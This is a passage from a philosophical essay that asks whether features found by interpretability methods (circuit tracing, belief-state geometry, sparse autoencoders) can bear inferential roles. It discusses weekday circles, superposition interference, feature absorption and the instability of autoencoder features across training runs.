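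One objection to the second premise is that each sentence produces its own pattern in the hidden units. For "Dogs have fur", the four values are 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues reply that people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, while a pattern lasts only while the network processes the sentence. The network's *disposition* to produce the pattern does last, but the same weights produce all of its dispositions, so we cannot say that one was active while another was idle.

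The philosopher Andy Clark replied that discreteness can appear at a higher level of description than units and weights. One of his examples was NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce written English. Its weights look as disorderly as Network A's. But when researchers grouped the patterns in its hidden units by similarity, those for vowels separated from those for consonants, with finer groups inside each. Copies trained from different starting weights produced similar groups. If Clark is right, networks can share something that a list of their weights would not show, which answers the third step of the argument. Stich, replying to a later version of Clark's position called "dog-legged realism", described their differences as relatively fussy and technical, though connected to much larger issues.

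Clark's reply leaves open whether the groups of patterns have any effect in the network. A researcher can sort patterns by similarity even if the sorting makes no difference to the rest of the network. Interventions on single features can settle this. In the Dallas experiment, suppressing *capital* left *Texas* almost unchanged, and Lindsey and colleagues could distinguish the route through Texas from the direct one. Distinguishing the routes is close to asking which belief Clouseau used, a question that Ramsey and colleagues thought had no clear meaning for a network like theirs. They had conceded that their argument would be "seriously undermined" if someone found a hidden discrete code, and put the burden of finding one on their critics.

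Features still do not amount to beliefs. *Texas* is active only while the model processes a suitable prompt, so the point about kangaroos applies to it too. The model's standing information that Austin is the capital of Texas would have to be in the weights that lead from *Texas* and *say a capital* to *say Austin*. To test whether that information is discrete, researchers could change those weights and check whether the model loses this fact and keeps the rest, as Henry did. Barez and colleagues discuss attempts at such changes, called knowledge editing. An inferentialist would expect the change to affect some related inferences. A model that no longer treated Austin as the capital should also stop concluding that the state's governor works there, but it should still be able to name the capital of California.

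### What "distributed" means

The second step also infers the absence of discrete parts from shared weights without enough argument. Tim van Gelder's 1991 survey of the concept of distribution helps show what is missing by separating two properties that the word "distributed" often covers. Let R(*c*) be the set of units or weights that a system uses to represent the content *c*.

- A representation is *extended* if R(*c*) has more than one member.
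- Representations of several contents are *superposed* if R(*c*) is the same set for all of them.

Van Gelder took the second property to be the important one. A code that uses (1, 1, 0, 0) for French and (0, 0, 1, 1) for law is extended but not superposed, since each content has two units to itself. The code with (½, ½, ½, ½) for French and (½, ½, −½, −½) for law is both. (Two contents in four units would not count as superposition in the interpretability researchers' narrower sense.)

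Superposed storage does not by itself rule out discreteness, as a small example shows. Suppose an output unit for *formal writing* should respond at strength 1 to law and at strength ½ to French. Adding the law pattern to half the French pattern gives suitable weights:

(½, ½, −½, −½) + (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) = (¾, ¾, −¼, −¼)

Every weight now depends on both associations. But subtracting ¼ from all four weights removes the association with French and leaves the one with law unchanged. Each association is therefore functionally discrete, although neither has its own weights.

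This works because the two patterns are at right angles and the output unit only adds. Network A has overlapping input patterns and nonlinear hidden units, so there may be no similar way to remove one sentence from it, and Ramsey and colleagues did not try. Their second premise may well be true of Network A, but it does not follow from the network's storage being distributed.

### Does one role need one pattern?

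In the example, French has the same pattern whatever else the passage is about. Paul Smolensky, whose account of connectionism Ramsey and colleagues drew on, thought that real distributed representations would be less tidy. He imagined a network whose units stand for small properties, and asked which pattern represents coffee. One way to find out is to subtract the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee. This leaves properties such as *hot liquid*, *burnt odour* and *brown liquid touching porcelain*. But subtracting the pattern for an empty can from the pattern for a can of coffee leaves something more like brown granules. These patterns partly resemble one another, but no single pattern occurs in all the contexts and means *coffee*.

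Coffee can still have a single role in this example, because a role in implication-space semantics includes what follows under every addition. *Coffee* implies *hot* when we add *in a cup* but not when we add *in a can*, much as *bird* stops implying *flies* when we add *penguin*. Other inferences, such as from *coffee* to *comes from a plant*, hold in both cases.

The coffee example is more of a problem for identifying what bears the role. If the pattern changes with context, we can't tell from its shape which patterns are occurrences of the same item. An inferentialist could identify them by their role instead, but only if the rest of the network treats the patterns alike. Researchers could test this by copying the coffee pattern from a sentence about a cup of coffee into one about a can of coffee. If the model's output still implied that the coffee comes from a plant, and didn't imply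 that it is hot, the two patterns would be interchangeable, which would be a good reason to count them as one bearer. If the copied pattern had no effect, or made the output imply that the coffee is hot, each pattern would be a separate bearer with a narrower role.

### Units, directions and clusters

Several kinds of item could carry a role in a network:

| Candidate | When it is present | Main difficulty |
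|---|---|---|
| Unit | The unit's value is high | Most units take part in several representations |
| Direction | The activation vector measures high along it | It assumes the same pattern in every context |
| Cluster | The activation vector falls within a certain region | One vector can be in only one of a set of separate clusters |
| Curved set | The activation vector lies at some point on a curve or surface | Points between the observed ones may represent nothing |
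| Whole state | All the units have certain values | The same state rarely occurs twice |

A direction is a better candidate for carrying a role than a single unit, because several directions can be present at once in the same units. But Smolensky's example suggests that a single direction may be too rigid when the pattern for one content varies with context.

Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, proposed clusters as the vehicles of content in simple networks. The four hidden values for "Dogs have fur" define a point in a four-dimensional space, and every other input also defines a point. In a trained network, these points often form clusters. On Shea's view, each cluster is one vehicle, and small differences between the points inside it do not matter. This explains how training can create a new representation, by bringing scattered points together.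 It also gives Clark's higher level of description something definite to refer to, and Shea uses it to argue against eliminativism.

Shea thinks a cluster's content depends on the network's inputs and outputs and on the circumstances in which the cluster developed, so its role alone is not enough. He also argues that the only reason to accept a way of dividing up a trained network's states is that it lets us assign useful contents. Theories of content often assume that we already know what the vehicles are and only have to work out what they mean, which is reasonable for a classical computer because engineers designed its symbols. If Shea is right about trained networks, inferentialists cannot list the features first and then read off their roles, and will have to adjust the list and the roles together.

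He also requires that, within one thinker, representations with the same content be physically similar. If the patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a can are far apart, they cannot belong to one vehicle on this view, even if they have the same consequences. A strict inferentialist would drop this requirement and group patterns by role alone. But the bearer of the role might then be an arbitrary collection of states, as Ramsey and colleagues said of the networks that store "Dogs have fur".

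Clusters also combine poorly. A layer has one activation vector per token, so if *French* and *law* were separate clusters, no vector could be in both, and the network would need a third cluster for French law. Ten properties that can occur in any combination would need 1,024 clusters but only ten directions. Shea acknowledges that his theory does not make such systems fully compositional, and he doesn't extend it to conceptual thought. A compromise is to look for clusters inside a small part of the space, where a network could represent one variable, such as the day of the week, and leave the rest for everything else.

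### The days of the week

In several language models, the days of the week lie in order around a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found this in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping the directions in a sparse autoencoder that were most similar to one another. They argue that the whole plane containing the circle is one feature, because it does not break down into simpler ones. Their definition allows two ways of breaking down:

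- The parts may be statistically independent. Latitude and longitude could be like this.
- The parts may never be active together. Breeds of dog could be like this, since a dog of one breed is not also of another.

The circle fails both tests. We can infer much about a day's vertical position from its horizontal position, so the two are not independent. No single measurement across the plane is zero for most of the days. In practice, both tests are matters of degree. The weekday group ranked ninth out of 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2.

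To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. Both did better on months, where Mistral got 125 of 144 right and Llama got 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 of the weekday problems and 10 of the month problems right. So a model can have the arrangement without being able to make the inferences that would make it useful.

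They then intervened on the two larger models. In a prompt about Monday, for example, they replaced the part of the activation vector that gives the position on the circle with the position for Thursday. They set the rest of the vector to its average over all the prompts, so that no other trace of Monday could affect the answer. If the model used the circle, "two days from Monday" should now produce "Saturday". They did this for every problem and every replacement day, for a total of 294 weekday experiments per model.

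In the early layers, moving the position on the circle to that of another day had almost the same effect as replacing the entire vector with one from a prompt about that day. With a plane fitted directly to layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score in that layer's test ended up 2.58 higher than the old one's on average, or odds of about 13 to 1 in its favour. With the plane found by the sparse autoencoder, the difference was 2.01. But the autoencoder's plane worked better in other layers. In layer 6 it gave a difference of 2.32, while the plane fitted to layer 8 had no useful effect. The interventions stop working after about layer 15, where the model copies the information about the day to the last token of the prompt.

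This is strong evidence that the position on the circle carries the role of a premise. The same two dimensions represent all seven days, and the conclusion depends on both the position and the number of days to add. But it doesn't show that the model adds by moving around the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Feucht and others in which Llama solves cyclic problems with ordinary base-10 addition, even though it represents the days in a circle.

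It is also unclear whether the bearer is the whole circle or just seven places on it. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift the representation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday. They took this to mean that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues tested that idea in three models and mostly found against it. Their main results, from Llama 3.1 8B, are:

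| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the output change smoothly as researchers steer around the circle from an early layer? | No. It changes little near each day and quickly in between |
| How far does the time of day move the representation around the circle? | At most 6.3 degrees, when neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart |
| Do other phrases move it as far? | Yes. "Very rainy" has an effect of similar size |
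| Does steering halfway to the next day change the hour the model predicts? | By less than 0.02 hours |
| Does steering by the same amount in a direction off the circle change it? | Yes, by one to two hours |

The last two rows matter most to an inferentialist. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday has none of the consequences it would need to mean something like "midnight on Monday", even though its position suggests that meaning. The information about the hour that the model does use lies almost at right angles to the circle.

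Gupta and colleagues also tested sentences that leave the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". The representation stayed on the line from the centre through one of the two days and moved inwards by about a quarter, rather than moving around the circle towards Tuesday. In 16-token excerpts from ordinary web text, the days formed seven separate groups once the researchers removed the shift that the rest of the passage caused in all of them.

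So a cluster seems to carry the role of *Monday*, and the circle is the arrangement of the seven clusters. An earlier study had reported smooth behaviour under steering, but this occurred only when researchers steered close to the output. Gupta and colleagues note that the days of the week are themselves discrete, and that colours might give a different result. They also say it is not yet certain how reliably low sensitivity to steering identifies meaningful states.

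### States that license the same predictions

All of these candidates are parts of a network's state. We could instead ask what the whole state leads the network to predict. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, offers an exact way to do this. In *Computational Mechanics* (2001), Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield treat two histories as equivalent if every possible future has the same probability given either one, and they call each class of equivalent histories a *causal state*. Different causal states therefore always lead to different predictions, as *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* notes.

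This closely resembles the definition of a role by its range, although Shalizi and Crutchfield were studying patterns in physical and statistical processes, not meaning. If two histories lead to the same predictions about every future, they still do after the same token is added to both. Later tokens are like added premises, and the predictions are like conclusions. The definition covers only half of a full role, because it treats two histories as the same whenever the same things follow from them, even if they reached that state for quite different reasons.

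Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used this theory to predict what a transformer would represent. One of their illustrations is a source that repeatedly produces 0, then 1, then a random digit. It has three hidden states: about to produce the 0, about to produce the 1 and about to produce the random digit. An observer who sees only the digits has to work out which state the source is in. The observer's *belief state* is a list of probabilities for the hidden states, and each new digit changes it by a fixed rule:

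new belief = *bT* / (sum of the entries of *bT*)

Here *b* is the old belief and *T* is a table for the observed digit, which gives the chance that each hidden state produces that digit and moves to each other state. Suppose the observer starts with no information and sees a 1. The source certainly produces a 1 in the second state and does so half the time in the third, so the second is twice as likely to have produced it. After the source moves on, the probability is 2/3 that it is about to produce the random digit and 1/3 that it is about to produce the 0. If the next digit is a 0, the same rule gives the second row of this table:

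| Digits so far | Belief: 0 next, 1 next, random next | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chances of 00, 01, 10 and 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0 |

All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the next two digits. A test based only on the next token would therefore assign them the same role, although they have three different roles under the full definition. Training rewards a transformer only for predicting the next token, but a transformer that ignored the difference between these beliefs would predict worse one step later.

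Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sources like this and looked for the belief states. One source, called Mess3, has three hidden states and produces three tokens. Plotting every belief it can lead to gives a fractal, a shape whose parts repeat its overall pattern at smaller and smaller scales. Using linear regression, they found a plane in the transformer's 64-dimensional residual stream where the activations formed nearly the same fractal. The shape appeared gradually during training, and it was still there when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. It collapsed to a point when they shuffled which belief went with which input, so the regression had not simply produced the shape they were looking for.

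The second source produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer can have 36 different beliefs about it, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. The researchers could not recover the arrangement of these beliefs from any single layer, but they could recover it from the activations of all the layers joined together. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95), but not distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). Since a whole layer was not enough, no single unit or direction in a layer could have carried these roles, but the researchers could still tell the roles apart and find them in the network.

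Shai and colleagues wrote the sources themselves, so they could calculate every belief in advance, which interpretability researchers usually can't do. The sources had at most five hidden states. For ordinary language, the beliefs would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model could store them only in compressed form. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the transformers used the representations to update their beliefs. And they mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the second source perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly. Their method can therefore fail to find what carries a network's predictions even when the predictions are all correct.

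### From tokens to beliefs

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) later examined how a transformer arrives at these states. Attention can draw on many earlier tokens, but it adds up a separate contribution from each. According to the paper, the states in the middle of the network therefore follow a restricted rule, which starts from the belief with no information and adds the change each token would have caused by itself.

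For the source that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit, this rule gives "probabilities" of 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 after the digits 1 and 0. The correct probabilities are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The rule counts the evidence from each digit separately, but the two digits together rule out more than the sum allows. For the same reason, adding up the effects of *bird* and *penguin* would not show that one defeats the other. Even so, the rule closely matched the observed intermediate states over a central range of the settings tested. A transformer that ends up with the right belief must correct the sum in later steps.

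### Whole states with separate parts

A whole state is poorly suited to carry the role of something like *French*. Almost every passage puts a large model into a different state, so *French* would have to be something that many states share. Shai and colleagues say that one belief state may involve several features and one feature may appear in several belief states. A whole state is more like everything a speaker is committed to at a given moment than like a single claim.

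However, a whole state can have parts that vary separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that when a source consists of independent parts, transformers represent the beliefs about each part in a set of directions at right angles to the others. Transformers tend to start with this separation even when the parts are not fully independent and separating them loses information. They then add dimensions to recover what was lost.

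Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended this to sources made of two simple agents that respond to each other. They prove that if an observer's beliefs about the two agents are independent at the start, they stay independent even though the agents influence each other, because the observer sees everything that passes between them. A network can then store a separate list of probabilities for each agent instead of one longer list covering every combination. If the first agent has three hidden states, and the second has three hidden states and two possible actions, the combined list needs 3 × 3 × 2 − 1 = 17 dimensions, but the separate lists need only (3 − 1) + (3 × 2 − 1) = 7.

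The transformers they trained had learned the shorter form. A linear readout recovered the belief about each agent almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). The researchers then replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence and left the other unchanged. If the two parts are separate bearers, the transformer should then predict what an ideal observer with that mixed pair of beliefs would. The replacement closed about 98% of the gap between having no effect and matching this ideal. Partial replacements produced intermediate predictions, so the points in between have roles here, unlike those on the weekday circle.

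This is the discreteness that Ramsey and colleagues could not find in Network A. The beliefs occupy patterns spread over many units, but each can change without the other and has its own effect on what the network predicts. Each is still a passing state, not a standing belief like Henry's about the car keys. Ehrlich and colleagues also could not steer every source they tried in this way, and they found that recording the agents' behaviour in less detail can break the separation.

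They also prove that any process that produces two streams of symbols is equivalent to some pair of agents responding to each other. Being able to describe a source as two agents is therefore not evidence that a network represents it that way. Dividing the same process differently would give different parts with different roles, and researchers would need interventions to find out which division the network uses.

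## How the choice of directions changes the roles

Researchers can divide an activation vector into features in more than one way, and different divisions can give features with different roles. If a feature's role makes it the feature it is, as the strong thesis holds, then a network has definite features only if something favours one division over the others. Some changes of direction, however, leave all the roles unchanged.

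### Rotating a network and re-splitting its states

The French statute had the activation vector (3, 3, 1, 1), which is four times the French pattern plus twice the law pattern. A later unit for *formal writing* had the weights (¾, ¾, −¼, −¼). Suppose engineers rotate every vector in this layer by multiplying it by a matrix *R*. They also multiply the weights *W* that read the vector by the inverse matrix *R*⁻¹, and adjust the earlier weights so that these now produce *R***h** where they used to produce **h**. The later units receive the same totals as before, because

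*WR*⁻¹ · *R***h** = *W***h**

One possible *R* has the patterns for French, law, dialogue and question as its four rows. (Strictly, this one includes a reflection as well as a rotation.)

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for the French statute | (3, 3, 1, 1) | (4, 2, 0, 0) |
| Weights of the *formal writing* unit | (¾, ¾, −¼, −¼) | (½, 1, 0, 0) |
| Total for *formal writing* | 4 | 4 |

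The French feature used to be a pattern over four units and is now a single unit, so the code has changed from distributed to local. The same inputs still activate the feature and it still has the same effects, so its role is unchanged. Being distributed therefore makes no difference in itself to a feature's role, at least when the next step only computes a weighted sum.

Re-splitting is different because it leaves the network alone and changes only the researcher's description. If **d**₁ and **d**₂ are two directions with strengths *a* and *b*, then

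*a***d**₁ + *b***d**₂ = ((*a* + *b*)/2)(**d**₁ + **d**₂) + ((*a* − *b*)/2)(**d**₁ − **d**₂)

The statute's vector is 4**d**₁ + 2**d**₂, where **d**₁ is the direction for French and **d**₂ is the direction for law. The same vector can be written as 3(**d**₁ + **d**₂) + 1(**d**₁ − **d**₂). We can call the new directions *sum* and *difference*. The coefficient of *difference* is positive when French is stronger than law and negative when law is stronger.

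| | French and law | *Sum* and *difference* |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths for the statute | 4 and 2 | 3 and 1 |
| Effect of each on *formal writing*, per unit of strength | +½ and +1 | +1½ and −½ |
| Total for *formal writing* | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4½ − ½ = 4 |

In the first description, both features are reasons to expect formal writing. In the second, one of the features counts against it. Both descriptions still give the right total for every combination of French and law.

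Researchers can't use interventions to choose between the two descriptions either. If they remove *difference* from the statute's vector, the total for *formal writing* rises to 4½, as both descriptions predict. In the first description, removing *difference* amounts to lowering French from 4 to 3 and raising law from 2 to 3. When a network only adds, each description correctly predicts the results of interventions defined in terms of the other.

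### What might favour one split

Besides adding, real networks apply nonlinear steps, which rule out most rotations. Suppose each unit in a layer outputs zero when its input is negative, so that the inputs (1, −1) give the outputs (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 90 degrees gives (1, 1), which the units leave unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention two changes that such a layer does allow: reordering its units, and scaling a unit's input up while scaling its output down to match. Single units are therefore special in these layers, even though most respond to several unrelated things.

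Thresholds in later units can favour a split less directly. A unit that is active whenever law exceeds 1 has one premise, law, on the French–law description, but two, *sum* and *difference*, on the other. The same network could also contain a unit that is active whenever French and law add up to more than 5, which has two premises on the French–law description but only one, *sum*, on the other.

Sparsity favours the description with fewer active features. For a French page about gardening, one description needs only French, while the other needs both *sum* and *difference*. But if every page were a French statute, with French and law equally strong, *sum* alone would be enough. So which description is sparser depends on the text researchers use, even if the network stays the same.

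We could also prefer the features that give the simplest rules, as the Apperception Engine did with its theories. Simplicity and sparsity can conflict, though, as an example from Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, helps to show. They imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small sparse autoencoder might learn these six features, while a larger one might learn all nine combinations, such as *blue square*. If all the directions have length 1, colours are at right angles to shapes, and each colour or shape has strength 1, the two lists compare as follows:

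| | Six features | Nine features |
|---|---|---|
| Active for a blue square | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of strengths, which training penalises | 2 | about 1.41 |
| Rules needed if each colour and each shape has one consequence | 6 | 18 |
| Exclusions | Colours exclude colours, and shapes exclude shapes | Every feature excludes the other eight |

The penalty in a sparse autoencoder favours the nine colour-shape combinations. An inferentialist would probably choose the six separate colours and shapes, because *blue* can then be a premise by itself and combine with any shape. With the nine combinations, no feature corresponds to *blue*, so we have to state its consequence three times, once for each shape.

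### When overlapping directions interfere

Superposition forces many directions to overlap, and an overlap can add an inference to a role by accident. Suppose the directions for *chess* and *Portugal* are at right angles to each other, and each has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction for *measles*. If the measles feature has a threshold of 0.5, then chess or Portugal alone at strength 1 measures only 0.3 along the measles direction and doesn't activate the feature, but both together measure 0.6 and activate it.

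| Active features, each at strength 1 | Measure along *measles* | Is *measles* active? |
|---|---|---|
| *chess* | 0.3 | No |
| *Portugal* | 0.3 | No |
| *chess* and *Portugal* | 0.6 | Yes |

An article about a Portuguese chess champion would therefore activate *measles*, in the same pattern as *rattling*, *snake* and *dangerous*. If we count all such activations as good implications, the role of *chess* includes leading to *measles* when *Portugal* is also active. A researcher who tested *chess* on simpler passages would record a different role, which would hold only while few features were active. It would also be limited to moderate strengths, since *chess* alone at strength 2 measures 0.6.

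A network can correct for some overlaps. For example, it could detect measles by taking the measure along *measles* and subtracting 0.3 times the measures along *chess* and *Portugal*. This detector gives 0 for *chess* and *Portugal* and 0.82 for *measles*, so it makes no mistake in this case. But the correction uses up two of the layer's dimensions, and a layer with far more features than units has too few dimensions to correct for every overlap.

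We can roughly estimate how many features can be active at once before false activations appear by treating directions as random. In a layer with 2,304 units, like those of Gemma-2-2B, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. If 16 features are active at strength 1, their combined measure along an unrelated direction is typically about 0.08, and a measure above 0.5 by chance is practically impossible. With 64 active features, the typical size is 0.17, and about one unrelated direction in 750 would pass the 0.5 threshold, or about 22 false activations in a list of 16,384 features. Learned directions are not random, and related features probably overlap more than random directions do.

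A defender of the causal version of role semantics can treat passages that activate many features as abnormal conditions. This is one of the few cases where we can state normal conditions without assuming what the features mean, because we only need to count the active features. However, inferences from several premises need several active features, so excluding these passages can also exclude some of those inferences.

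Interference also affects the tools for finding features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that, under assumptions about how the superposed directions are arranged, even an ideally trained sparse autoencoder generally does not recover the true features. The more features a direction interferes with, the more the autoencoder underestimates their strengths, and it misses some features entirely. When it misses a feature, researchers lose that feature's role and every inference in which it would have been a premise or a conclusion for something else.

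### Inferences that sparsity hides

Sparsity causes a more serious problem for inferential roles, because it tends to hide implications that have no exceptions. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with four artificial features with directions at right angles to each other in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was active 25% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, always at strength 1. When the four were independent, a sparse autoencoder with room for four features recovered them perfectly.

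They then changed one thing. Feature 1 became active only when feature 0 was, so that it implied feature 0, as *penguin* implies *bird*. The autoencoder now learned the following:

| Learned feature | When it is active | What it adds to the rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | Feature 0 without feature 1 | Feature 0 |
| B | Feature 1 | Features 0 and 1 together |
| C and D | Feature 2 or feature 3 | The same feature |

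The autoencoder still rebuilds the vectors perfectly, with one active feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, since the specific feature has absorbed the general one. They prove that it lowers the training loss in this kind of hierarchy.

They found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B. One autoencoder for its third layer has a feature that seems to mean *starts with S*. It detects such words with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. But it doesn't activate on the word "short", although the model can spell that word and a linear classifier finds the first letter in its activation vector. A feature for variants of "short" activates instead. Its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the classifier's direction, about a fifth of the cosine for the *starts with S* feature. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes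 about as much along the classifier's direction as the *starts with S* feature does when active.

To check that the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues measured how far the score for the correct letter exceeded the average score for the other letters. Removing the "short" feature had a much larger effect on this measure than removing any other feature. When they took the *starts with S* part out of the "short" direction and repeated the experiment, the feature no longer had a significant effect. This control matters because a cosine of 0.12 could also have been accidental interference, like the overlap between *chess* and *measles*.

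If a researcher reads the roles from the list of active features, *short* by association rules out *starts with S* instead of implying it, because the two are never active together on this word. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives a geographical example. India is in Asia, but an autoencoder may learn one feature for India and another for Asia except India. An inferentialist looking for the exclusions that give concepts their content would then find that India excludes Asia.

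Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a broad feature divides into several narrower ones as the autoencoder gets larger. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines both in terms of sets. In splitting, the narrower features hardly overlap, and together they cover about the same cases as the broad one. In absorption, the general feature remains but misses some cases of the more specific concept. Chanin and colleagues found a harmless split in which one feature covers words starting with a capital L and another covers words starting with a lowercase l. We can recover *starts with L* by joining the two features with "or". When absorption causes a *starts with S* feature to miss some words, we can't tell from that feature which words are missing.

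Sparsity removes the implications that make up a role from the record of which features are active, but the network still retains them. In the toy model, feature B responds to feature 1 and contributes features 0 and 1, so the implication from feature 1 to feature 0 appears as a difference between what activates B and what B adds. What activates B corresponds to Dummett's circumstances of application, and what B adds corresponds to his consequences of application. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this mismatch could help researchers recover hierarchies, though they warn that it can have other causes.

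The mismatch also complicates circuit tracing, which uses sparse features too. If a *Dallas* feature had absorbed part of *Texas*, the graph for the Dallas prompt could show a direct route to "Austin" even if the network always used a representation of Texas. The choice of dictionary can therefore affect whether a step looks like an inference or a memorised link.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds for Gemma-2-2B and some for small Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders, but no size or sparsity removed it. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes over. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, where attention has already moved the spelling information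 to another token. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders* describes a later measure that avoids that limit by calculating each feature's contribution to the classifier directly.

### Different lists from the same network

Leask and colleagues asked whether any sparse autoencoder finds *canonical* features, meaning a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. They trained eight autoencoders, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, and also used two existing autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B.

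One test of completeness moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some made the rebuilt vectors more accurate, which shows that the smaller autoencoder had missed something. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for "make sure", and the one with 768 had nothing similar. Other features made the rebuilt vectors less accurate because the smaller autoencoder already covered the same information. These had to replace the corresponding features in the smaller autoencoder. Some corresponded to several features, as a feature for *blue square* would correspond to both *blue* and *square*.

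One experiment tested whether features divide further by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first. The second autoencoder approximated each of the 49,152 original directions by combining about four from a list of 2,304 simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, combined directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with E, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. However, the simpler directions explained only 55% of the variation in the original ones.

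This decomposition makes some inferences look too easy to an inferentialist, because if the *Einstein* direction contains a *scientist* direction, the network does not need a later step to get from one to the other. But the *Einstein* direction also contains *starts with E*, and an account of meaning has to distinguish important parts from incidental ones. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical features exist and recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

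Williams and colleagues question why anyone should expect a single correct list of features. Biologists describe cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one, and a part at one level often has its own mechanism at the next. On this view, *Einstein* and *scientist* could both be proper features at different levels. This reply works well for nested features, but less well for *sum* and *difference*, which are neither larger nor smaller than French and law. If a pluralist also accepts *sum* and *difference* as features, whether French is a reason to expect formal writing depends on which description is used, which is hard to reconcile with the strong thesis.

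A list of features can also change when its size stays the same. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched features one to one to maximize their average similarity, once by what activates each feature and once by what it adds. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each match. Only 42% of about 32,000 features were shared for one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, and 30% of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B.

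More runs helped only a little. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of each one's features still appeared in none of the others. Many of these were hard to interpret, but one run had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well. The closest feature in another run responded to characters inside longer, often foreign words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of what the model really uses.

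But their test compares directions, and two directions could differ while having the same role. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites a study under review that also compares features by removing them or substituting one for another. That comparison is closer to what an inferentialist would want.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared across runs. They found that 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. A feature only needed a similar direction to count as reappearing, which is an easier test than the one for Pythia. Masking the reliable features damaged both the rebuilt vectors and the model's predictions much more than masking four times as many unreliable ones. The unreliable features tended to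 respond to word fragments and punctuation.

Although the unreliable features changed direction from run to run, together they occupied nearly the same part of the space each time, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial case with 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because there are many ways to split up the same plane, as with French and law. In such cases, it would make more sense to assign a role to the plane than to any direction in it. The experiment shows that this mechanism could produce the instability, but not that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

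### Repairs and their limits

Changing the training method can make the lists more stable, usually at some cost in accuracy. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several methods on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features:

| Method | Average number active | Variation explained | Features in at most 5% of runs | Features in at least 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of strengths | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
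| Keep only the 64 strongest (TopK) | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Learn a threshold for each feature (JumpReLU) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| Train for several levels of sparsity at once | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |

Longer training helped at first, but about 8% of the features in the TopK version were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

They propose pooling the features from many runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the features that reappear most often and training the result briefly. The new autoencoder performed about as well as an ordinary one, both in accuracy and on a standard set of interpretability tests. But this method requires training several autoencoders first. The final training also made some features less reproducible again, which suggests that the less stable directions help with accuracy. Other proposals they describe include tying directions to examples in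 the data, training on text generated by the model, and ordering features so that the first few give a rough version of the vector.

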